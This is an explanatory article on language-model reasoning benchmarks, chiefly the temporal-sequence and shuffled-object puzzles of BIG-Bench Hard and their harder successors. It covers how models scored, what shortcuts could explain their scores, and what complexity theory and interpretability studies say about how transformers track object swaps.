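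The other error is in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which studies whether language models go along with others' answers. Qwen2-72B answered that Jessica could have gone to the movies from 7pm to 8pm, although Emily had seen her at the airport at that time. When the testers asked why, its reply mentioned the conflict but kept the answer, suggesting that the question might be logically inconsistent. The other answers it had seen may have influenced it, so the mistake is weak evidence about how it reasons on its own, though the interval it chose is one that the text names.

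### From 56% to 99%

Paranjape and colleagues tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on the puzzles. They report these scores:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three solved examples, answer only | 55.8% |
| Chain of thought, with examples that the model wrote itself | 19.7% |
| Sub-questions, with worked examples from other tasks only | 49.5% |
| Chain of thought, with examples that people wrote | 81.8% |
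| Sub-questions, after a person corrected five examples | 88.0% |

The answer-only score is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is hard to interpret. A model would score 50% if it always ruled out two of the four options and guessed between the other two, or if it solved a third of the puzzles and guessed on the rest.

Chain of thought helped only when the examples were good. With examples written by people, the score was 26 points higher than with answers alone. With examples written by the model, it was below chance for four options, so many of the replies probably ended without naming any option. Part of the difference between scores may come from the models used, because the answer-only score is from Codex, while the self-written chains of thought and the sub-questions are from InstructGPT.

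In *ART*, short for automatic reasoning and tool-use, the model splits a problem into numbered sub-questions, following examples from related tasks. At first, this method did slightly worse on these puzzles than Codex had with no written reasoning. One of the researchers then corrected five wrong solutions by adding steps that check, for each option in turn, whether the person is free between those hours. With the corrected solutions in the prompt, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 88.0%.

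The added steps follow the second method described above, which tests each option against the sightings. The model could evidently compare times well enough once the prompt showed it which comparisons to make. Its earlier mistakes must have come largely from not organizing the problem, as when it used an evening sighting to rule out the morning.

These scores may differ from those in the original BBH paper because the answer formats differ. Suzgun and colleagues had models answer with the letter of an option, while Paranjape and colleagues had them write out the interval, which they regard as harder. Paranjape and colleagues therefore adapted the prompts with human-written reasoning to their format.

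Chain-of-thought prompting has since become a standard setting for these tests. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, prompts the model to think step by step and end with "So the answer is" and its choice, so that a program can find the answer in a long reply.

By early 2025 the puzzles were close to useless for comparing leading models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 98.8%, or 247 of the 250 questions. A better model could answer at most three more questions correctly, and a single mislabelled question would affect a comparison as much as a real difference in ability.

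### Making a harder benchmark

Saturation was the main reason for replacing BBH, but *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also describes faults in the old tasks. Many had so few possible answers that guessing scored well, and some had shortcuts. The questions were mostly short and took few steps to solve. The temporal-sequence task seems to have all four faults, since it gives four options, is about a dozen lines long, and can be solved with a single subtraction.

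Each replacement task requires a similar skill to the old one. The researchers tested it on two reference models and kept making it harder until both scored below 70%.

This procedure ensures room for improvement, but because the designers kept the features that made the reference models fail, the tasks are likely to be especially hard for those two models and others like them. A model with different weaknesses could score higher without being more capable overall. The scores are therefore more reliable for tracking progress over time than for ranking models released around the same time.

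*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also changes how a model's scores on the tasks combine into one number. An ordinary average lets a model make up for a complete failure on one task with high scores on others. The harmonic mean of *n* scores,

*H* = *n* / (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + … + 1/*a*ₙ),

gives the low scores much more weight. For two tasks with scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50% and the harmonic mean is 18%. A single score of zero would make the formula unusable, so the researchers first add one percentage point to every score.

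One very low score can sharply reduce the total. Suppose a model scores 99% on 22 tasks and 0% on the remaining one. Adding the extra point makes the scores 100 and 1, so the harmonic mean is 23 / (22/100 + 1/1), or about 19%, while the ordinary average would be about 95%. The best general-purpose model in the paper had a harmonic mean of 9.8%, and the best model specialized in reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini, had 44.8%. The 9.8% means that the general-purpose model got almost nothing right on several tasks, not that it failed nine questions in ten.

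### The calendar task

In the successor to the free-time puzzle, the solver receives several people's calendars for a week and has to find the longest meeting that all of them can attend, then count the possible slots for a meeting of that length. Some calendars list the hours when a person is busy and others the hours when they are free. The program that writes the questions picks the blocked times at random.

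A small example shows what this involves. Suppose Anna and Ben have these free hours:

| Day | Anna is free | Ben is free | Both are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9:00–11:00 | 10:00–12:00 | 10:00–11:00 |
| Tuesday | 1:00–3:00 | 1:30–4:00 | 1:30–3:00 |
| Thursday | 2:00–4:00 | 1:00–3:30 | 2:00–3:30 |

The longest possible meeting is 90 minutes, and it fits on either Tuesday or Thursday. Now suppose that Ben needs half an hour free before any meeting. On Tuesday his free time starts at 1:30, so the meeting can't start until 2:00 and can last only an hour. On Thursday he is free from 1:00, so the meeting can still start at 2:00. The longest meeting is still 90 minutes, but it now fits only on Thursday.

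The real questions have many such conditions. A participant may live in another time zone, need time for lunch, refuse meetings over a certain length, be willing to miss part of the meeting, or offer to free up a particular part of the day. The solver has to adjust the intervals for each condition before comparing them.

There are no options to choose from, so the rule about unnamed intervals has nothing to work on, and a guess is very unlikely to be right. These are the scores from early 2025, along with the share of questions on which the length alone was right, where the paper gives it:

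| Model | Length and number of slots | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 68.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.5% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | not given |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | not given |

"High" is the setting at which o3-mini reasons longest before it answers.

Counting the slots is harder than finding the length because the solver has to find every slot of the greatest length and exclude any that a condition rules out. In the first version of the example, a solver that overlooked Thursday would still find the right length from Tuesday, but would miscount the slots. When o3-mini had the right length, it also had the right number of slots about seven times in eight. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had the right length, its count was right only one time in ten, which suggests that its few correct lengths were often lucky.

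The same Gemini model scored 98.8% on the old puzzles and 0.5% on the new ones. The new puzzles have more people, days and conditions, ask for two numbers, and offer no answer options. A model that could correctly rule out the times when someone was seen might still fail because of any of these differences, so the drop in score doesn't show that the model solved the old puzzles by a shortcut. Testing for a shortcut would require changing only the wrong options in the old puzzles.

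DeepSeek R1's score of zero is more surprising, since it too was trained to reason at length before answering. The marking gives no credit for partly correct answers, so the score doesn't show whether R1 misunderstood the task or made a single slip in each question.

All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the scores show how far the new task was beyond the models of that time. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are no guide to how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

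### Separating reasoning about time from recalled facts

The free-time and calendar tasks are about invented people, so a model cannot answer them from knowledge of the world. Many other tests of temporal reasoning use real events. For example, a question about which team a footballer played for in 2015 may come with a text that lists the player's clubs and dates. A model that has learned the player's career from its training data could answer without using the text, and its score would reflect memory as well as reasoning.

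*Test of Time* (2024) makes this criticism of tests built from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as who held which office when. It adds that earlier research had found shortcuts in these datasets, and that their simple structure leaves out most of the arithmetic needed to answer real questions about time. It therefore uses artificial facts to test reasoning about the order and logic of events, and tests calculation with dates and times separately.

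To collect the calculation questions, the researchers began with a small set from existing benchmarks and the web. They showed these to 15 annotators, who proposed new kinds of question. The researchers then went through the proposals by hand and removed those that turned on unusual special cases or needed extensive knowledge, such as knowing the whole calendar by heart. They sorted the rest by the operation required:

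| Category | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|
| AddSubtract | Add a number of days, hours or minutes to a date or time, or subtract it |
| Compare | Put dates or times in different formats in order |
| Duration | Work out the difference between two dates or times |
| Schedule | Find shared free time among several blocked periods |
| Timezone | Convert between time zones |
| Trick | Handle a question with a slight twist |
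| MultiOp | Combine several of these operations |

The categories help to explain why the calendar task is so much harder than the puzzle it replaced. A free-time puzzle is a simple case of Schedule with one person, and it only requires comparing hours in a single format. The calendar task needs Schedule for several people, Duration to find the longest slot, and sometimes Timezone and AddSubtract to apply the conditions. A wrong answer could come from any of these. A tester could also run the model on *Test of Time* to see which operations it often gets wrong in isolation, though a model might perform each one correctly and still fail to combine them.

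Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) first showed in *UnSeenTimeQA* that language models rely on memorized facts when they answer questions from existing benchmarks. Their own test describes artificial events that nobody could look up on the web, so the text contains everything the solver needs.

The events in temporal-sequence puzzles can happen one after another or in parallel. Suppose a driver starts loading a van at 9:00, loading takes 20 minutes and the trip takes 40. The solver only has to add these times in order to find that the van arrives at 10:00. Now suppose a second van arrives at 10:30 and a plane can leave only when both vans are there. The solver has to keep two timelines and take the later arrival, so the earliest departure is 10:30. Delaying the first van by 20 minutes doesn't change the plane's departure, but delaying it by 40 minutes moves the departure to 10:40.

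Uddin and colleagues tested five language models and found that they struggled with parallel events and with answers that depended on much earlier events. Neither difficulty arises in the free-time puzzles. Each sighting has its own start and end time, so a mistake about one does not carry over to the next, as it can in a chain of events where every later time depends on the earlier ones.

Using invented facts prevents a model from answering from general knowledge, but it can still memorize the test. The 250 temporal-sequence puzzles are also about invented people, and they have been public with their answers since 2022. Testers can reduce the risk of memorization by using a program to generate new scenarios. Even then, a model may have learned the pattern of the questions from older examples, as with the HANS templates.

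## Shuffled-object puzzles: following the swaps

In a shuffled-object puzzle, three, five or seven people each start with something different, such as a coloured ball, a book or a dance partner. They then swap in pairs, with as many swaps as there are people, and the question is what one of them has at the end. The result of each swap depends on the earlier ones, unlike the sightings in a free-time puzzle, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong.

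*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives two more rules for these items. Everyone takes part in at least one swap, and no pair swaps twice in a row, since the second swap would undo the first. Two items reprinted in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) fit both rules. In the five-person item, Alice swaps with Dave, Claire with Eve, Alice with Bob, Dave with Claire, and Alice with Claire. In the seven-person item, Bob and Gertrude swap twice, but Gertrude swaps with Dave in between.

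### Forwards with a table, backwards with a name

The obvious way to solve a puzzle is to keep a table of who has what and update it after every swap. Suppose Alice starts with a green book, Bob with a red one and Claire with a blue one:

| | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | green | red | blue |
| After Alice and Bob swap | red | green | blue |
| After Alice and Claire swap | blue | green | red |
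| After Bob and Claire swap | blue | red | green |

If the question is about Claire, the answer is the green book. A solver can also find it by working backward. Claire's last swap was with Bob, so Bob had the book she ended up with just before that swap. The previous swap was between Alice and Claire, so Bob already had the book then. He got it from Alice in the first swap, and Alice started with the green one.

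A solver working backwards has to remember only one name at a time (Claire, then Bob, then Alice) and can skip any swap that doesn't involve that person. In the five-person item above, Eve's final ball changed hands only once, while Alice's went from her to Dave, then to Claire and back. Two questions about the same story can therefore differ in difficulty.

But the question comes last, so someone who reads the puzzle once, in order, doesn't know whose book will matter and has to keep track of all three books or reread. Moving the question to the front would not help much, because any of the three could still end up with Claire.

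The puzzle would be easier if the question named an object instead. In one of the swap puzzles in *SanSi* (2026), Dov holds a coin, Eli a hat, Bo a scarf, Kim a key and Jill a cup. Dov swaps with Kim, Eli with Jill, Jill with Kim, and Eli with Dov. A reader who knows from the start that the question is about the cup can follow it from Jill to Eli to Dov and ignore the other two swaps.

### Counting only one person's swaps

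*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that when a question was about one person, models' written reasoning sometimes treated only that person's swaps as relevant. In the book example, a model reasoning this way would skip the swap between Alice and Bob. It would have Claire get the green book from Alice and then the red one from Bob, and would wrongly answer "red".

With three people, we can count every case to see how often this shortcut works. There are three possible pairs for the first swap and two for each later one, because no pair swaps twice in a row. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sequences of three swaps. The question can be about any of the three people, so there are 36 cases in all.

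Apart from the names, there are only two kinds of sequence. In six of the twelve, the first and last swaps are between the same pair, and in the other six, all three pairs are different. Here is one of each, with A, B and C for Alice, Bob and Claire and the same starting books as before:

| Person asked about | AB, AC, AB: right answer | AB, AC, AB: shortcut | AB, AC, BC: right answer | AB, AC, BC: shortcut |
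|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | green | green | blue | blue |
| Bob | blue | red | red | blue |
| Claire | red | green | green | red |

The shortcut gives the right answer for one person in each sequence, or 12 cases out of 36. A model that always used it would score the same as random guessing, so a high score on three-person items rules it out as the model's usual method.

On the two larger items, the shortcut gives the right answer only for Eve in the five-person puzzle and for Claire and Fred in the seven-person puzzle. Eve is an easy case because she swaps only once, with someone who hasn't swapped yet. Two items are too few to estimate how often the shortcut works on larger puzzles.

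A different rule solves every three-person item without tracking. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that a rearrangement is called odd or even according to the number of swaps needed to produce it. Three swaps always produce an odd rearrangement, so with three people, one ends up with their own object and the other two have each other's.

That alone doesn't help a guesser, because any of the three could be the one who got their own object back. But the sequence of swaps shows who it is. If the first and last swaps are between the same pair, the two people who never swapped with each other end up with each other's objects, as Bob and Claire do in AB, AC, AB. If all three pairs are different, the middle pair end up with each other's objects, as Alice and Claire do in AB, AC, BC.

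A model could learn this rule from enough examples, or it could memorize the 12 sequences. A tester could find out which by adding a fourth swap, since the rule works only for three swaps. The larger puzzles are much harder to memorize. Before requiring everyone to take part, there are 10 × 9⁴ = 65,610 possible sequences for five people and over 1.3 billion for seven.

### From guessing to 100%

BBH has equal numbers of items with three, five and seven people, so guessing would score 22.5% on average. Kearns lists every item as having seven options, which would imply a chance score of 14%.

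Paranjape and colleagues tried the puzzles on GPT-3-family models in 2023 and compared their results with the best published one:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three solved examples, answer only | 22.4% |
| Chain of thought, with examples that the model wrote itself | 19.4% |
| Sub-questions, without running code | 18.1% |
| Chain of thought, with examples that people wrote | 36.3% |
| Sub-questions, with code | 37.7% |
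| Sub-questions, with code, after a person corrected five examples | 99.9% |

If the three sizes were equally common in the test, as they are in BBH, guessing would give the same score as the answer-only prompt. On the free-time puzzles, the same kind of prompt had produced a score of 56%, well above chance. Good examples of written reasoning also helped on the shuffled-object puzzles, but the models still got nearly two thirds of the items wrong.

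These averages don't show whether the models failed because there were too many people or too many swaps, since the two always increase together. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, separated them. In their version, HandSwap, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and swap up to ten times. Each figure comes from 50 stories, and chance is about 33%:

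| Model | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 45% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 84% | 47% | 39% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

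All three models scored 100% when there were no swaps, so they could parse the question. Without chain of thought, Llama 3 70B's accuracy was close to chance by the third swap. Its accuracy was much higher when it wrote out its reasoning.

GPT-3.5 gained little from it after the first swap, and the prompt may be part of the reason. The "reasoning" line in the prompt's worked example states only what the person holds after all the swaps and omits the steps in between. The two swaps in the example also cancel out, so the answer is the object the person started with.

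The GPT-4o row without chain of thought is misleading because the model seems to have reasoned in writing anyway. On a similar task, in which people standing in a line swap places, its replies grew longer as the number of swaps increased, even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. The correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.35 for Llama 3 70B.

GPT-3.5's errors don't seem to come from the one-person shortcut. GPT-3.5 scored 45%, while the shortcut would have scored at least about 67%. After two swaps between different pairs, the shortcut gives the right answer for two of the three people, and if the same pair swaps twice, it is right for all three.

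The shortcut sometimes works, however. In another version of the line task, people moved a given number of steps instead of swapping places, and Rezaee and colleagues were surprised that the models did better. They noticed that the models tended to add up each person's moves separately. That works for steps to the left or right, because where one person goes doesn't depend on where the others are, but it fails for swaps, because what Claire gets from Bob depends on what Bob got from Alice.

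Models small enough for a phone could still be near chance on the original puzzles in 2026. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on newly generated items. It was close to chance with three, five and seven objects. Even with the solving method in the prompt, it scored 38.0% on three-object items, which is within the margin of error of chance (33%). Gemma 3 1B was near chance with five and seven objects. The test compared the probabilities each model gave the answer options, so neither model could write out steps.

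For leading models, the puzzles were finished by early 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to think step by step, got 100% of them right.

### When the model can run code

The jump from 37.7% to 99.9% in Paranjape and colleagues' results came from a person correcting five of the model's programs to show it how to store each person in the puzzle with their object and how to write a swap. A computer then tracked the objects by running the model's program. The model only had to copy the starting positions and swaps into the program, which it did almost perfectly.

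A near-perfect score with code therefore shows that a model can turn a short story into a program, but not whether it could have followed the swaps itself. Both abilities are useful, though running the program is more sensible in practice. A swap score is hard to interpret unless the tester says whether the model could run code.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports the same problem with another task, in which the model had to work out whether long combinations of "true" and "false" were true. Making the expressions longer hardly made them harder, because the model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. The benchmark therefore replaces some of the "true"s and "false"s with sentences like "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate.

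No such trick protects a swap puzzle. However long the list is, each line becomes one simple instruction in a program.

### Swaps that cancel out

The successor task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH) has seven people and a very long list of swaps, most of which have no effect. The program that generates the puzzles adds many pairs of swaps that undo each other, which the old rules excluded. For example, Alice and Bob swap books and then swap them back.

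Some items also name swaps and refer to them later. In the printed example, dancers keep changing partners. Early on, Fred and Claire switch partners, a swap labeled Action 1. Much later, "Action 1 repeats", and right after that Fred and Claire switch partners again. These last two switches cancel out, but a reader has to remember or look up Action 1 to see this.

A solver can save a lot of work by crossing out such pairs first. In the list AB, CD, DC, BC, CB, AE, crossing out CD with DC and BC with CB leaves just AB and AE. But two matching swaps may not cancel if another swap comes between them. In AB, BC, AB, the two AB swaps don't cancel, because Bob has swapped with Claire in the meantime.

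According to the paper, models usually updated the whole situation after every swap instead, and some ran out of room before answering.

Going backwards would also have required less writing. With seven people and pairs chosen at random, a given person takes part in two of every seven swaps on average, so a solver going backwards through 200 swaps would have to write a new name only about 57 times. Writing a full table after every swap would take 1,400 entries.

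These are the scores from early 2025:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15.0% |
| Random guessing | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0% |

Only o3-mini did clearly better than guessing, and several models did worse. According to the paper, scores below chance came mostly from replies without a usable answer, because the model reached its output limit or its text degenerated before it had finished. Such replies are scored as wrong, whereas a random guess is right one time in seven.

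Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, ran out of room before answering 25% of the 200 items, but this explains only part of its low score. It got 18 items (9%) right. If it answered the other 150, it was right on 12% of those, which is no better than guessing, so it had lost track of the objects even when it reached an answer.

DeepSeek R1's score can't be broken down in the same way without knowing how many items it finished. If all its answers were guesses, it would have had to finish about 42% of the items to score 6%.

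### Tracking or endurance

A model could follow single swaps reliably and still fail on such a long list. If it gets 99% of single swaps right, it will get through seven swaps without a mistake 0.99⁷ ≈ 93% of the time, but through 200 swaps only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. A large drop in accuracy from the old task to the new one can therefore come from length alone.

But a steady error rate doesn't seem to explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's results. It got every old item right, so it must have made very few mistakes per swap. If it made mistakes on 0.2% of swaps, it would still follow 200 swaps without error about two thirds of the time. Unless the lists ran to well over a thousand swaps, it must have made mistakes more often on the long lists, or something new in them, such as the named actions, must have caused mistakes.

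HandSwap provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. With chain of thought, Llama 3 70B scored 82% to 84% on stories with five to eight swaps, but only about 60% on those with nine or ten. A steady error rate would produce a smoother decline, though some of the drop may be chance because there were only 50 stories of each length. Ten swaps is also very few by BBEH standards.

A search for 2026 scores on the BBEH swap task alone found none. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) does report how often models failed to give a usable answer on BBEH as a whole. Dividing the share of correct answers by the share of replies that contained an answer gives the last column:

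| Model | Correct | No usable answer | Correct when there was an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 49.6% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 58.3% | 46% |

The three models have almost the same score for different reasons. Llama nearly always answered and was usually wrong. GPT-OSS wrote about nine times as much and usually gave no answer, but it was right on 46% of the problems it did answer. Those may have been the easier ones, so it would not necessarily score 46% overall if its output length were unlimited.

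GPT-OSS's score rose only from 19.1% to 20.8% when it got eight attempts at each problem and needed just one success, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose by 11 points. GPT-OSS seems to fail on the same problems almost every time, as it would if they were too long for it.

Small models still struggled with BBEH in 2026. *ReSyn* (2026) compared models of around seven billion parameters with a rule that always gives the most common correct answer for each task. The ordinary instruction-tuned model did worse than this rule. Training on automatically generated reasoning problems raised the score on the whole benchmark to 14.29%.

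To separate a model's ability to track an object from its ability to handle a long puzzle, a test has to vary the demands on one without the other. *SanSi* does this only in part. Its items contain *k* swaps that move the object in question and *k* that don't, with *k* equal to 1, 2, 4 or 8. Because both numbers increase together, a drop in performance at *k* = 8 could come from the longer chain of relevant swaps or from the additional irrelevant ones.

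A tester could instead keep two swaps that affect the answer and gradually add others that don't. If the score fell, the model would be struggling with the length of the list or with ignoring irrelevant swaps, since the chain it has to follow stays the same. To test tracking, the tester could lengthen that chain while keeping the total number of swaps fixed. In both cases, the tester should count unfinished replies separately from wrong answers.

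A puzzle can also ask for more than one person's object. In the swap task from *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the model has to state where all five items are at the end. It has only a 1 in 120 chance of guessing the whole arrangement, and it can't find the answer by following a single person backwards through the swaps. Even two or three swaps can therefore be a demanding test of tracking.

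## How language models keep track of objects internally

When a model names the right ball at the end of a swap puzzle, its answer doesn't show how it combined the swaps. Researchers have tried to find out by proving what certain kinds of model can compute and by examining the numbers inside a model as it works. Many studies of these numbers use a test about boxes and their contents, which Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*.

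### The box test

The text lists the contents of seven boxes and then reports up to twelve changes that each add, remove or move objects. The model must say what a particular box contains at the end. Suppose Box 1 contains a book, Box 2 an apple and Box 4 a brain. Someone moves the book into Box 2, puts a bell into Box 4, and then moves the bell and the brain into Box 5. Box 2 now contains the apple and the book, and Box 4 is empty.

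Kim and Schuster designed the test after finding a flaw in earlier evidence. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained a small classifier to predict the contents of seven beakers from the internal numbers of two language models, and it was right about 75% of the time. But each instruction affected at most two beakers, so repeating the opening description would have been right 62.7% of the time. In another 24.9% of cases, the beaker had been emptied by an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker", which reveals the answer by itself. The classifier was right on 86.8% of both kinds of easy case combined and on only 3.1% of the rest.

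The main version of the box test therefore has no instruction that simply empties a box, and Kim and Schuster scored boxes with changed contents separately from unchanged ones. A model that repeats the opening description gets every unchanged box right and every changed box wrong. Kim and Schuster also compared models with a program that guesses up to three objects for each box from the clauses that mention it.

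GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 did better than the guessing program and was still right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to a box. But its accuracy fell quickly when some instructions were to "move the contents" of one box to another without naming them, so that the model had to know what the first box contained.

Unlike the GPT-3 models, the GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code. Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches tracking because a programmer has to follow the values of variables. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing models with versions trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 did clearly better at 13 and 70 billion parameters, but hardly better at 7 billion. Extra training on arithmetic raised Llama 7B's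 accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed only from 4.3% to 5.9%. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, reached 64.9%.

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) found tracking in much smaller models. They used short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and compared the probabilities that a model gave to right and wrong endings, so the model didn't have to write an answer. Pythia models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. Human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and then recalled a location. They were right 87% of the time on the simplest stories and 65% on stories with three objects. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at every level.

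The two sets of results are compatible, because following one object through a story is easier than listing everything in a box after several changes. Pythia's training text also included some code, so its success doesn't show that models can learn tracking from prose alone.

### What swaps demand in theory

In the box test, the last instruction that names an object usually shows where it is. That doesn't hold for swaps, because "Claire and Bob swap" doesn't name the ball that Claire receives. Theoretical work on tracking therefore concentrates on permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects.

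Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. Each layer revises all the lists at the same time, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. A fixed-depth transformer has the same number of layers regardless of the text's length, so a longer text adds parallel work but doesn't allow a longer chain of steps.

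Theorists compare such a model with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each output yes or no. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines a circuit's size as its number of gates and its depth as the longest path from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve when their gates can count, for example by outputting yes if at least half of their inputs are yes.
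- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates that take only two inputs, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the length then adds only a fixed number of steps.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains more, but nobody has proved it.

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. He showed how to turn any such problem into a question about the order of five objects after a long series of rearrangements. If constant-depth circuits could answer that question for series of any length, they could solve every problem in NC1.

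This matters for language models because fixed-depth transformers can only solve problems in TC0, as Lee (2026) explains in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. The result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows at most logarithmically with the length of the text. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no such model can follow an unlimited number of swaps among five people in one pass through its layers. Asking about only one person, as the puzzles do, doesn't remove this limit, because five copies of a circuit that could answer for one person would give the whole arrangement.

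A circuit can get around the limit when it tracks three people. Their six possible arrangements correspond to the ways of turning and flipping a triangle, and a flip reverses the direction of later turns. The circuit can count the flips before every turn at once, use each count to give that turn a plus or minus sign, and add up the signed turns. This takes a constant number of steps. A shortcut also exists for four people, but none is known for five.

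The limit on transformers remains conditional because the separation of TC0 from NC1 is still unproven. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), published in November, lists it as an open problem, and Lee still calls it a conjecture. AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in 2026, but the results that Aaronson (2026) reports in a blog post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, do not settle this one. Those results are proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.

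### Why writing steps helps

A model that writes out its reasoning avoids the limit, because each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers. It can write down who has what after every swap, so the next pass only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement. Lee cites a 2024 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer can track permutations of five objects in this way if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input.

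Lee also measured the effect on Qwen3.8-27B, using permutations of five items. Without visible reasoning, the model gave the right arrangement after two permutations in only 3 of 100 tests. It usually copied the second permutation as its answer. With reasoning, it was right in 96. It was also right in all 50 tests with 32 permutations, writing about 230 to 250 tokens per permutation.

The theoretical limit from Barrington's result only concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it can't explain the failure on two permutations. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough network can do the task in one pass by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Seven swaps need three rounds of this, and 1,000 swaps need ten. Large models have dozens of layers, which is more than enough for a seven-person puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard. If a model fails on one, the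 cause is what it has learned or how it handles the text.

### Two methods that small models learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas investigated how transformers keep track of objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, mostly a Pythia with 160 million parameters, on a million sequences, each with 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current arrangement without writing any reasoning.

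Every model whose method the researchers could identify used one of two methods. They found no evidence that any model goes through the permutations one at a time, an obvious method that would take a layer for every permutation.

In the tree-like method, the model combines neighbouring permutations, then combines the results. Suppose Alice, Bob, Claire and Dave each start with their own book and make four swaps, which are Alice–Bob, Bob–Claire, Claire–Dave and Alice–Dave. The first two swaps can be combined without knowing the others, and so can the last two:

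| Swaps | Alice gets the book of | Bob gets the book of | Claire gets the book of | Dave gets the book of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice–Bob, then Bob–Claire | Bob | Claire | Alice | Dave |
| Claire–Dave, then Alice–Dave | Claire | Bob | Dave | Alice |
| All four | Alice | Claire | Dave | Bob |

Here "the book of Claire" means whichever book Claire has when that pair of swaps begins. In the second row, Alice gets Claire's book. The first row shows that Claire by then has the book Alice started with, so Alice ends with her own book. Combining four swaps takes two rounds, and combining 100 permutations takes seven.

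The other method starts with parity, the odd–even rule behind the shortcut for three-person puzzles. If each odd permutation counts as 1 and each even one as 0, then for a whole sequence,

parity = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) mod 2,

where each *e* is the 1 or 0 of one permutation and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by two. Suppose a sequence consists of a swap, a rotation of three objects, and two more swaps. The rotation takes two swaps, so the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the parity is odd. That rules out half of the arrangements, leaving 60 of the 120 possible with five objects, or three of the six possible with three. The model can count the odd permutations in a few layers. It then uses a tree-like process to choose among the remaining arrangements.

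### Evidence for the two methods

The researchers first used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal numbers. In both kinds of model, deeper layers contained the final arrangement for longer sequences, with the length growing roughly exponentially, as expected from combining in a tree. In the parity models, a probe could also read the parity from early layers. With three objects, a probe gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third after roughly the second layer, as expected if only the parity were known.

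Information can be present in a model without affecting its answer, so the researchers also tested which information the model used. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final arrangement. Then, at a chosen layer, they replaced the model's internal numbers with those from the original sequence, from the first position up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer returned. In deeper layers they had to replace a longer stretch, because information about the early permutations had already moved to later positions. In parity models, replacing a medium stretch could restore part of the answer but leave its parity wrong, so these models evidently handle parity separately from the rest of the answer.

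Attention patterns gave further evidence that the two kinds of model work differently. In the early layers of the parity models, some attention heads focused almost entirely on odd permutations, as they would if they were counting them. The researchers found no such heads in the tree-like models.

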